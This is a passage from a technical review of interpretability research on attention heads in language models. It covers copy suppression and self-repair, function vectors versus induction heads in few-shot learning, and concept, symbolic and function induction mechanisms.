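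Another part of self-repair is anti-erasure. Suppose a component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and it looks as if something has repaired the other 0.7x. Copy suppression is a special case of this more general pattern, carried out by an attention head. Rushing and Nanda also found the pattern in individual neurons of the last MLP layer, usually in small groups that varied with the text. In the smallest Pythia model they examined closely, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

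Rushing and Nanda also doubted that backup heads are a separate type, so "backup name mover" may be too narrow a label, as "negative name mover" was. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even when no other head has been removed. They also began to do so when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the regular name movers read. Perhaps several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it also removes the signal that the job needs doing. Rushing and Nanda's broader iterative inference hypothesis is that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer refines. This fits the backup heads well, but previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to have other heads that can replace them.

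### What the account leaves open

The copy suppression account describes what head 10.7 does when it acts, but does not predict when it will act or how strongly. Much of the difficulty is in explaining the head's query. If the query depended only on the direction in the residual stream that encodes a predicted token, recalculating the head's attention from that direction should have preserved most of its effect, but it preserved only 25%. Including related words and corrections fitted to each token raised this to only 61%. In the IOI task, the rest of the name movers' signal affected head 10.7 slightly more than the direction for "Mary" did.

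These results do not suggest that the head has an unrelated second job. The two parts of the signal tend to matter on the same prompts, and in IOI the same name movers write both. In the worst failures of the 61% version, the head was mostly attending to capitalised words, often in cases where it should have suppressed them. But nobody has fully described the account's second step, in which the head detects a prediction.

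There is less evidence from other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test identified two of the three most negative heads on IOI. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in models as large as Pythia-6B. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, such heads were weaker, and the suppression seemed to be spread over more of them. The heads in these models did not divide clearly into positive and negative on IOI, so the models probably solve that task in another way.

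*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which examined how models list several correct answers to one question, also found suppression without dedicated heads. Attention in later layers lowered the logits of answers the model had already given, but most heads promoted some tokens and suppressed others. Suppression may therefore be more widespread than the specialised heads that made it easy to find.

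### Why would training produce such heads?

McDougall and colleagues offered three theories. One, which Wang and colleagues had already guessed, is that the heads limit overconfidence. Once a token is nearly certain, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is right, but increases it more if the token is wrong. Head 10.7 fits this theory well, because removing its direct effect turned GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But a head that suppresses copied words would have this effect regardless of why it formed.

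Another theory is that early layers learn a crude form of copying, because a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again, and negative heads form to correct it. The last theory is that the heads might cancel a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes each token look like a prediction of itself. This cannot fully explain the heads, since Pythia models use separate matrices and still have copy-suppression heads, though weaker ones.

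A toy model complicates the overconfidence theory, because a head that lowered logits made its predictions more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. With ordinary lists, the heads divided the range of numbers between them. When the numbers in each list were closer together, one head ended up copying all of them, and late in training the other began to lower the logits of the numbers it attended to. Removing this second head left accuracy unchanged but made the predictions less confident. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads adjust the copying in whichever direction training rewards. The comparison with GPT-2 is imperfect, however. The second head has the OV circuit of copy suppression, but it cannot respond to the first head's prediction because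 both are in the same layer.

Copies of a model saved during training give more direct evidence on timing. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked how three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, performed on the IOI task during training. Early on, all three preferred the repeated name, "John", for a period. At its low point, the smallest model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, although its loss on general text was still falling. Nine other training runs of that size showed the same dip.

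Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that did harm at the low point and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences with no repeated name. This improved the logit difference in every model, by 0.80 in the smallest. When they changed the name that these heads read at the first "John", the heads supported the new name instead, so they were copying the name they read.

Meanwhile, the head that does most to lower the repeated name's logit at the end of training was almost inactive. In the smallest model, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand training steps later, as the model recovered, it gave 85%. Dahiya and Blondin then copied only this head's final weights into the model at its low point. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same transplant moved it 68% and 41% of the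 way.

This order fits the crude-copying theory, and so do the probabilities. At its low point, the smallest model gave the repeated name a probability of about 2.4% and the right name about 1.2%. Copying was already doing harm when the model was far from certain of any answer, so overconfidence is a poor explanation for why suppression was useful at that stage.

The Pythia head lowers "John", the wrong answer, while GPT-2's negative heads lower "Mary", the right one. A single rule could produce both results if each head suppresses whichever name earlier layers are copying, but the Pythia head's attention and output do not show that it responds to predictions. Dahiya and Blondin do not explain why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may have no use until there is copying to correct, or the order may come from the training data. Deciding between these explanations would require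 altering copying during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

The origin of these heads is therefore less certain than what head 10.7 does after training. McDougall and colleagues concluded from head 10.7 that a component can appear to run a task-specific algorithm while following a much more general rule. Both earlier labels came from data in which the token that earlier layers copied was nearly always the right answer. On such data, a head that opposes the right answer behaves the same as one that opposes copying. Researchers needed ordinary text, where copying is often a mistake, to tell them apart.

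## Do induction heads or function vectors drive learning from examples?

In few-shot learning, a form of in-context learning, the prompt gives a few worked examples of a task. In the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", the right answer is "dirty". An induction head can attend to the words that followed the earlier colons, but "dirty" is not among them, so literal copying cannot produce it. In 2023, two teams found another candidate mechanism, a vector that forms inside the model and represents the task.

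### How to extract a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the end of the prompt. They worked mostly with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads. For antonyms, the method is as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts that contain antonym pairs and end with a new word. Average each head's output at the last token.
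2. Shuffle the answers, so that a prompt reads "hot: small, big: cold, clean:". The examples no longer show a consistent relationship, and "dirty" becomes less likely.
3. On the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of "dirty" rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Average these gains over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest ones. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept ten.
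5. Add up the average outputs of these heads on antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
6. Add this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The gain in step 3, averaged as in step 4, is a head's function-vector score, or FV score:

FV score = P(right answer, head's output replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt as it is)

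Heads with high scores are FV heads. If replacing one head's output raised the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 12%, that prompt would contribute 0.07 to the head's score.

Without any examples, GPT-J answered correctly 5.5% of the time, averaged over six tasks. Adding the function vector for the task raised this to 57.5%, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 it raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues tested only words that the model got right when it had real examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

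The vector does not contain the answer, because it comes from prompts about other words. It also has little effect when added in the late layers, which suggests that the model still has to compute the antonym after the vector specifies the task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method. They copied the whole residual stream at the end of a few-shot prompt, at one middle layer, into a prompt with no examples. Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy. The copied vector, or task vector, could override the examples in a prompt. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list but the vector came from prompts that showed how to pick the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. A task vector includes everything in the residual stream at that position and layer, whereas Todd and colleagues'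 method identifies particular heads that researchers can compare with induction heads.

### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, made this comparison in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2 model, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an FV score and an induction score, which measures prefix matching on repeated random tokens.

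They then compared the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was only 5–15%. The scores were nevertheless correlated. In most models, the top FV heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score. Removing many induction heads will therefore remove some FV heads too.

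To separate the effects of the two kinds of heads, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2% of FV heads, and vice versa. In the largest Pythia model, which has 1,024 heads, removing 20% by induction score meant removing about 205 heads while sparing the 20 or so strongest FV heads. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the FV heads.

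In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy much more, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

The few-shot test somewhat favored FV heads, even on new tasks, because the FV score selects heads that raise the probability of the right answer on few-shot tasks, while the induction score only measures attention on random tokens. But this advantage cannot explain why removing a large share of the induction heads did no more harm than removing heads at random.

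Removing a group of heads also measures only their net effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied heads that respond to the examples' labels in three Pythia models. Some supported the right answer and others, the "cancellers", opposed it. On one task in the 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporters lowered the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it. Wang did not select these heads by FV score, so the cancellers may not be FV heads in Yin and Steinhardt's sense. The models were also poor at these two-choice tasks. In the same model, removing the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%.

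### Why earlier studies credited induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt think the main reason is the choice of measure. Their "token-loss difference" is Olsson and colleagues' loss-based score with the sign reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. The two measures therefore rank the two kinds of head differently.

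An experiment on larger models suggests why. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed 9% of the heads from a conventional 3-billion-parameter model and measured the loss at each position. Removing the FV heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. When the induction heads were removed instead, the increase kept growing with position. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.2 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the token-loss difference does not change, so this measure can miss most of what FV heads do. In this model, removing FV heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text.

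Correlation between the scores also misled researchers. Yin and Steinhardt cite ablations by Bansal and colleagues in 2023 and by Crosbie and Shutova in 2024, in which removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same effect when they removed induction heads, but not when they spared the top FV heads, so much of the drop had apparently come from removing heads that scored highly on both measures. Model size also contributed, because the most detailed work on induction heads used small models, where the two kinds of head are closer in importance.

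Factors other than size affect how much a model relies on each type of head. Kapl and colleagues also trained a model that grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one that ran some of its layers twice. In both, as in the conventional model, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. But the two unusual models depended more on induction heads than the conventional one did.

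FV heads have replaced induction heads as the explanation for few-shot accuracy in larger models. This is a replacement rather than a unification, because the function-vector account does not include the induction rule as a special case, and the heads that follow that rule most closely are largely unnecessary for these tasks. Induction heads still help explain why later tokens are easier to predict.

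The result also weakens the case for fuzzy induction, though it does not refute it. Olsson and colleagues' translation and labelling heads scored highly on literal matching, and a few heads like these could be among those that do both jobs. However, the new account is less complete than the old one. An induction head's rule specifies which token the head will promote, while a function vector specifies only a task, which later layers carry out by an unknown method.

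### Did FV heads begin as induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up as FV heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures to explain this pattern.

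One possible explanation is that induction heads are an early form of function vector (FV) heads, and the model replaces this simpler mechanism with a better one as it trains. This fits the evidence that induction heads appear first and that heads change from induction to FV but not back. FV heads also tend to be slightly deeper in the network, where one might expect more abstract computations. But some FV heads never had high induction scores, so they must have formed in another way. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before there were strong FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produced the early gains and FV heads the later ones.

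The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. A falling induction score would then mean only that a head had begun to divide its attention among more functions. This would explain why the two scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads outside the top 2% for induction still hurts performance a lot, which is surprising if induction is an essential ingredient. But a head at the 90th percentile for induction passes this filter and may still do some induction, which weakens the objection. The combination might also involve a more abstract kind of induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that a function vector could replace the output of such "symbolic induction" heads fully on one rule and partly on another.

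Later training studies make the first conjecture less plausible. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that the heads responsible for induction changed substantially during training in three models with about a billion parameters, and that even dominant heads lost the induction pattern. If induction heads often stop doing induction anyway, a decline in induction in a head that later becomes an FV head is weak evidence that one mechanism grew out of the other.

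A better test is to interfere with copying during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model trained with selected token positions masked. This masking reduced the model's accuracy on an artificial copying task by 66% relative to an ordinary model, but it still developed "abstractive" in-context learning, which goes beyond copying from the prompt. Strong copying therefore does not seem necessary for developing that ability. To test the conjecture itself, researchers would also need to track FV scores in a model trained this way.

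### Recognising a task and learning its mapping

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, tried to bring induction heads and task vectors under one account. They considered classification tasks, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative". At the end of the prompt, the residual stream holds a vector for the review, and the model's answer depends on two properties of these vectors:

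- Separability: whether a flat boundary can divide the vectors for positive reviews from those for negative ones.
- Alignment: whether the direction that divides them matches the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors, which the model uses to compute the logits.

They proved that accuracy cannot exceed the maximum separability. Accuracy reaches that limit if the two directions match and no other token has a higher logit than the labels. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, examples raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points but hardly changed separability. The model could already distinguish the reviews, and the examples mostly aligned that distinction with the labels.

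Previous-token heads contributed mainly to separability, and induction heads contributed mainly to alignment. Removing the top 10% of induction heads cut accuracy from 80.57% to 2.50%, while removing random heads left it at 79.13%. Adding the induction heads' outputs to a prompt without examples improved accuracy, so these outputs worked as task vectors.

This appears to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but the two teams selected their heads differently. Yang and colleagues ranked heads by how they attended on the classification prompts themselves, and did not exclude FV heads. Todd and colleagues had found that FV heads also attend mainly to the examples' answers on few-shot prompts, so many of them could have counted as induction heads. The geometric account explains what a useful head of either kind does to the residual stream, but not which kind matters more.

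An accuracy of 2.50% is also far below what the model would get by guessing among the labels, so it must usually have answered with something that was not a label. Three of the same researchers examined this kind of failure in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025). Task recognition means working out which answers are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning means working out which of them goes with which input.

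They measured a head's contribution to task recognition by how much of its output lies in the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. For task learning, they took that part of the output and measured how far it points towards the right label and away from the wrong ones. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of heads had different effects for the two types:

| Heads removed | Answers that were valid labels | Accuracy |
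|---|---|---|
| Task-recognition heads | Fell from nearly 100% to about 20% | Fell drastically |
| Task-learning heads | Fell by about 10% | Fell by about 30% |

Changing the prompts gave a similar result. The researchers scrambled the letters in the example texts, which left no mapping to learn. Removing the task-learning heads then had little effect on performance, but removing the task-recognition heads still reduced it greatly.

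Induction heads were mostly associated with task recognition. On average, the top 10% of them ranked in about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. They seem to help restrict the answer to the available labels more than they help choose among them. The paper says Yin and Steinhardt found a strong overlap between induction and FV heads, but they found that the scores were correlated and that the top heads overlapped little.

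Which heads drive few-shot learning therefore depends on the task. For classification, vectors built from task-recognition heads restored most of the accuracy in prompts without examples. Vectors built from task-learning heads worked better when the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, which has no short list of valid answers.

### How several examples form one vector

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how a function vector forms within a single prompt. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they restricted attention so that the last token could read only one example and the new input, and extracted a vector for that example alone. The function vector for the whole prompt was then close to a weighted sum:

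v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the vector for the i-th example, and wᵢ is a weight fitted across many prompts. The sum and the real vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt without examples recovered most of the real vector's effect.

FV heads differ from induction heads in how they distribute their attention over the examples. In a past-tense task, the pair "put: put" is ambiguous because it also fits the rule "repeat the word", while "go: went" is unambiguous. FV heads gave more attention to unambiguous examples, and more still when the examples could exchange information in earlier layers. On one past-tense task with ten examples, this exchange raised the share of attention on the three unambiguous ones from 32% to 61%.

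Fuzzy induction, as a nearest-neighbour method, should give the most attention to the examples that most resemble the new input, but these heads attend more to the examples that reveal the task. In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples that shaped the last token's query disrupted this pattern much more than replacing the new input did. Capitalisation tasks were the main exception. This is better evidence than the ablations that the algorithms differ, because it concerns what determines which examples the heads attend to.

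A weighted sum can hold only limited information, however. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed that a task vector acts like one additional example, blended from the others. They derived this from simplified transformers with linear attention. It implies that a single vector should fail on some one-to-one mappings that a single example cannot convey. They report that single vectors also fail on such tasks in real language models, and that adding several vectors to few-shot prompts improves performance. Function vectors may therefore explain simple word-to-word tasks much better than they explain few-shot learning in general.

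### The same task can have different vectors

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors still worked when they changed the layout of the prompt, but their 20 layouts differed only in the prefixes and separators around the examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made bigger changes, presenting seven relations, including antonyms, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles. A function vector thus represents something like "antonym in a multiple-choice question" rather than "antonym" in general.

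They then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format, and summed those outputs into "concept vectors". These heads were in similar layers to the FV heads, but the two sets barely overlapped. The top five heads of each kind had none in common in any of the four models.

To compare the vectors, Opiełka and colleagues mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations, so that the model would normally translate the last word. For "salty", they tried to steer the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 towards "sweet":

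| Format the vector came from | Main effect of the function vector | Main effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Pieces of French words | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

The concept vector represents the relation more generally, but it does not explain few-shot learning better, because the concept heads are not the ones that mainly produce the behaviour. The vector had almost no effect in prompts without examples, and when Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they again found the FV heads and not the concept heads. They suggest that concept heads may detect a relation that FV heads then apply, or may be a separate backup, but tested neither idea.

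## Does induction extend from tokens to words, variables and functions?

FV heads bring information about the task to the end of the prompt, but it is less clear how they extract it from the examples. They might be performing induction on something more abstract than tokens. Since 2025, researchers have described induction-like heads that work on whole words, on the variables in a pattern and on steps in a calculation. These heads all seem to find an earlier point in the context that matches the current one and carry forward what came next. If so, fuzzy induction would still hold in a more precise form, in which each kind of head matches a definite unit instead of relying on an undefined resemblance.

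### Copying whole words

Language models often split a word into meaningless pieces. Llama-2-7B reads "windowpane" as "window", "p" and "ane". Copying one token at a time is enough to repeat such a word but not to translate it, because the translation may have a different number of pieces. Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for heads that copy a whole word at once, which they called concept induction heads. They called the ordinary kind token induction heads. (The concept heads of Opiełka and colleagues are different, since they represent relations such as "antonym" and not words.)

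The search relied on the second token of a word:

1. Write a prompt with some random tokens and then a word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Repeat the random tokens and add only the first piece, "w".
2. Make a corrupted copy by replacing everything before the repetition with other tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appears in full.
3. Take one head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the intact prompt, and patch it into the corrupted one.
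4. Record how much the probability of "ax" rises at the next position.

concept copying score = P(second token, head's output patched) − P(second token, corrupted prompt)

A head that carries only the next token would contribute "w", which the prompt already contains. If "ax" becomes more likely, the head must have carried information about the rest of the word. Feucht and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,024 names and other terms. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the first token.

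Single heads had tiny effects. In Llama-2-7B, the top concept head, 14.1, raised the probability by 0.0011, and the next one by about a tenth of that. The attention patterns and ablations are therefore more important evidence. When "windowpane" was about to recur, token induction heads attended to "window", while concept induction heads attended to "ane", the end of the word, where models usually store its meaning.

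For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and then a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, which the model had to complete. In Llama-2-7B, the two kinds of head failed separately:

| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls sharply |
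| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The models can still copy English words after either ablation because both kinds of head can copy them. Feucht and colleagues call this the dual-route model of induction, after a theory in psychology that people read either by sounding out letters or by recognising whole words. Some people with brain injuries lose the letter route and may read "canary" as "parrot". When Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, it similarly paraphrased a sentence it had to repeat, turning "in many cases" into "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line.

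Another experiment showed that concept induction heads and FV heads carry different information. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they patched these outputs into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model produced the Chinese for "child". Patching FV heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language but not the word. One head can still have both roles, since 14.1 also had the highest FV score in this model.

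Token and concept induction heads also seem to read different information from the same vectors. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the heads' weights to filter Llama-2-7B's word vectors. With the concept heads' filter, sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing were correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unfiltered vectors. The token heads' filter emphasized the form of words, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

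The two routes are less separate in other models. Removing token induction heads from Pythia-6.9B also made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Removing concept induction heads from OLMo-2-7B made it worse at copying nonsense, and some of its top concept heads had copied single tokens earlier in training.

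How a concept induction head finds the right word is also less clear than what it does with that word. An ordinary previous-token head can mark "window" with the word before it, but "ane" is two tokens further on, so something else would have to mark the end of the word.

### Induction over variables

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the answer never appears in the examples. Each prompt has two complete triples of random words that follow the rule ABA or ABB, then a third triple without its last word. An ABA prompt might read "lamp fork lamp, rain desk rain, coin leaf", with the answer "coin". Literal induction cannot help, because "leaf" has not appeared before. Llama 3 70B was right 95% of the time.

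They proposed that the model solves the task in three stages:

1. Abstraction: at the second "lamp", heads in early layers attend to the first "lamp" because the words match. They copy its place in the triple and not the word itself, so the second "lamp" now carries the label "same as the first item", or A.
2. Symbolic induction: at the end of the prompt, heads in the middle layers attend to the last item of each complete triple and carry forward its label, A, as a prediction of the next variable.
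3. Retrieval: later heads use this prediction to attend to the A of the unfinished triple, "coin", and raise its logit.

To find the heads for the first two stages, Yang, Campbell and colleagues compared prompts that used the same words in different roles. "Lamp fork lamp" and "fork lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but that word is A in the first and B in the second. If patching a head's output from one prompt into the other moves the model towards the other rule's answer, the head must carry the role. To find retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished triple.

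Each test picked out a fairly small set of heads, with attention patterns that fit the proposal. Removing the highest-scoring heads for any stage quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers did as much damage only when almost all the heads in the model were removed. The variables were not perfectly abstract, however, because the outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contained some information about the particular words.

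Across all heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score for ordinary induction, but at 0.82 with the FV score. Yang, Campbell and colleagues concluded that ordinary and symbolic induction use separate heads, and that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they computed the FV score on ABA and ABB prompts too. The symbolic induction and FV scores therefore both measure how a head's output affects the answer on the same task, while the prefix-matching score measures attention on repeated random tokens.

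### Are function vectors the output of symbolic induction?

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), Melissa Wessel directly tested whether the induction stage normally produces function vectors. If it does, adding a function vector should make that stage unnecessary. The retrieval stage should still be essential, because the vector specifies a rule rather than a word.

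Wessel worked with Gemma 2 2B. For each rule, the function vector was the sum of the average outputs of 29 heads on prompts with ten examples. Wessel multiplied it by 25 and added it at layer 12 to prompts that contained only an unfinished triple, then disabled one stage at a time:

| Condition | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
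| Function vector, 7 induction-stage heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, 9 retrieval heads removed | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector fully replaced the induction stage on ABB and mostly replaced it on ABA. The 21-point loss on ABA means that the induction-stage heads still contributed. They could respond to the vector because it entered the model before they ran. Retrieval was necessary for both rules, as the hypothesis predicts.

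The scaling factor is a reason for caution, because at its normal strength the vector raised accuracy on ABA only from 1% to 2%. Accuracy reached 22% at five times that strength and 55% at ten times, and was back down to 21.5% at 100 times. The random vector shows that size alone does not produce the effect, but a vector at 25 times its usual strength may still act in ways that a normal one does not. The vector also came from all 29 heads, not just the seven induction-stage heads.

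The task is also simple, because the model only has to choose between two words that are already in the prompt. A function vector for antonyms has to lead to a word that is not in the prompt, so a retrieval head cannot retrieve it. Wessel's result therefore supports the claim that a function vector can perform symbolic induction on this kind of task, but it does not establish that all function vectors come from symbolic induction.

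Wessel also patched the outputs of induction-stage heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on ABA from about 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any words. Patching between prompts with no words in common gave only about two-thirds of the improvement in Gemma 2 2B, and about half in Qwen 3 4B. Symbolic induction heads in the smaller models thus seem to carry a mixture of the rule and the particular words.

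Models can also represent the variables without symbolic induction. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on only the ABA and ABB rules, with one example per prompt. These models developed abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They kept the two words of the unfinished triple in separate parts of the residual stream and, depending on the rule, rotated the vector so that the correct word was in the part the unembedding reads.

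Li and Webb then changed the model's internal representation of the rule from ABA to ABB, or the reverse, and checked whether the model gave the other rule's answer. With a large vocabulary, the transformers always did, as did a network with no attention. Evidence that a model represents variables therefore doesn't show that it performs induction over them. Li and Webb suggest that the missing heads may appear only with more varied rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

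### Carrying forward a "+1"

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". The model has to answer 7. With 16 examples, Gemma 2 9B did so 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues think it works as follows:

1. At the first "=", early layers compute 2, and the model expects it as the next token.
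2. The next token is 3. Previous-token heads attend from the 3 back to the "=" and record the mismatch at the 3.
3. At the last "=", other heads attend to the earlier answers, pick up the mismatch and write "+1". The model has already computed 6, and this changes it to 7.

They call the heads in step 3 function induction heads. The wiring is much like that of an ordinary induction circuit, because the heads find tokens that followed an earlier "=". A function induction head carries forward the function f(x) = x + 1, so the result depends on the new sum, whereas an ordinary induction head would carry forward an earlier answer, such as 3 or 5.

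Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. Replacing the previous-token heads' outputs also restored ordinary addition almost completely.

Each head contributes only part of the function. Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to prompts like "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally repeat the number. If x is the number to repeat, head 39.7 raised the logit of x + 1, head 32.1 raised the logits of all digits above x, and head 24.9 lowered the logit of x. The combined effect of nine heads was roughly "+1".

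They then tested whether the same six heads contribute to four other tasks:

- adding two to every sum
- answering multiple-choice questions with the letter after the right one
- moving each letter two places along the alphabet
- adding in base 8

Removing the heads substantially lowered accuracy on all four tasks. The model kept some of its accuracy on the two tasks with letters, so other heads must contribute to those. All four tasks involve moving an answer along an ordered sequence, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that the circuit can handle every kind of function.

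Base-8 addition also shows the limits of what the heads convey. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43, which is two more than the ordinary 41, but 60 + 16 is 76 in both systems, so the model has to add two only under certain conditions. Gemma had learned something like "+2", but not when to apply it. It made the right correction in only about 15% of the sums that needed one, and an unnecessary correction in 7% of the others.

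The evidence has other weaknesses. The circuit alone recovered only 78% of the effect that the altered examples had on the logits. Gemma was also more accurate when the right answer had already appeared in an example, so part of its success may come from literal copying. Ye and colleagues found similar circuits in three other models, but in Llama-2-7B, which got only 6% of the altered sums right, the combined effect was closer to "+2".

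### One template or several mechanisms?

All of these accounts fit the description "match, then carry the successor", with different units:

| Kind of induction | What the head matches | What it carries forward |
|---|---|---|
| Token | An earlier copy of the current token | The next token |
| Concept | An earlier point where the same word came next | The meaning of that word |
| Symbolic | The same place in an earlier triple | The variable in that place |
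| Function | An earlier "=" | The difference between the expected and the given answer |

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes such differences as choices within a general design. The match can be exact or approximate, and the model can copy the next token, a label or a function. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) surveys many of the same mechanisms but emphasises that they differ substantially in the information they carry and how they process it.

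There is good evidence that different heads perform different kinds of induction. Token and concept copying scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models that Feucht and colleagues tested. In Llama-2-7B, the function induction heads were in layers 29 to 31, while the ten strongest FV heads were all before layer 20. Ablations also support this, since models could still translate without their token induction heads and copy nonsense without their concept induction heads.

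The different heads can also develop independently. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* trained a model in a way that discouraged literal copying. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. Concept induction heads and FV heads still developed, and the FV heads remained important for tasks whose answers were not in the prompt.

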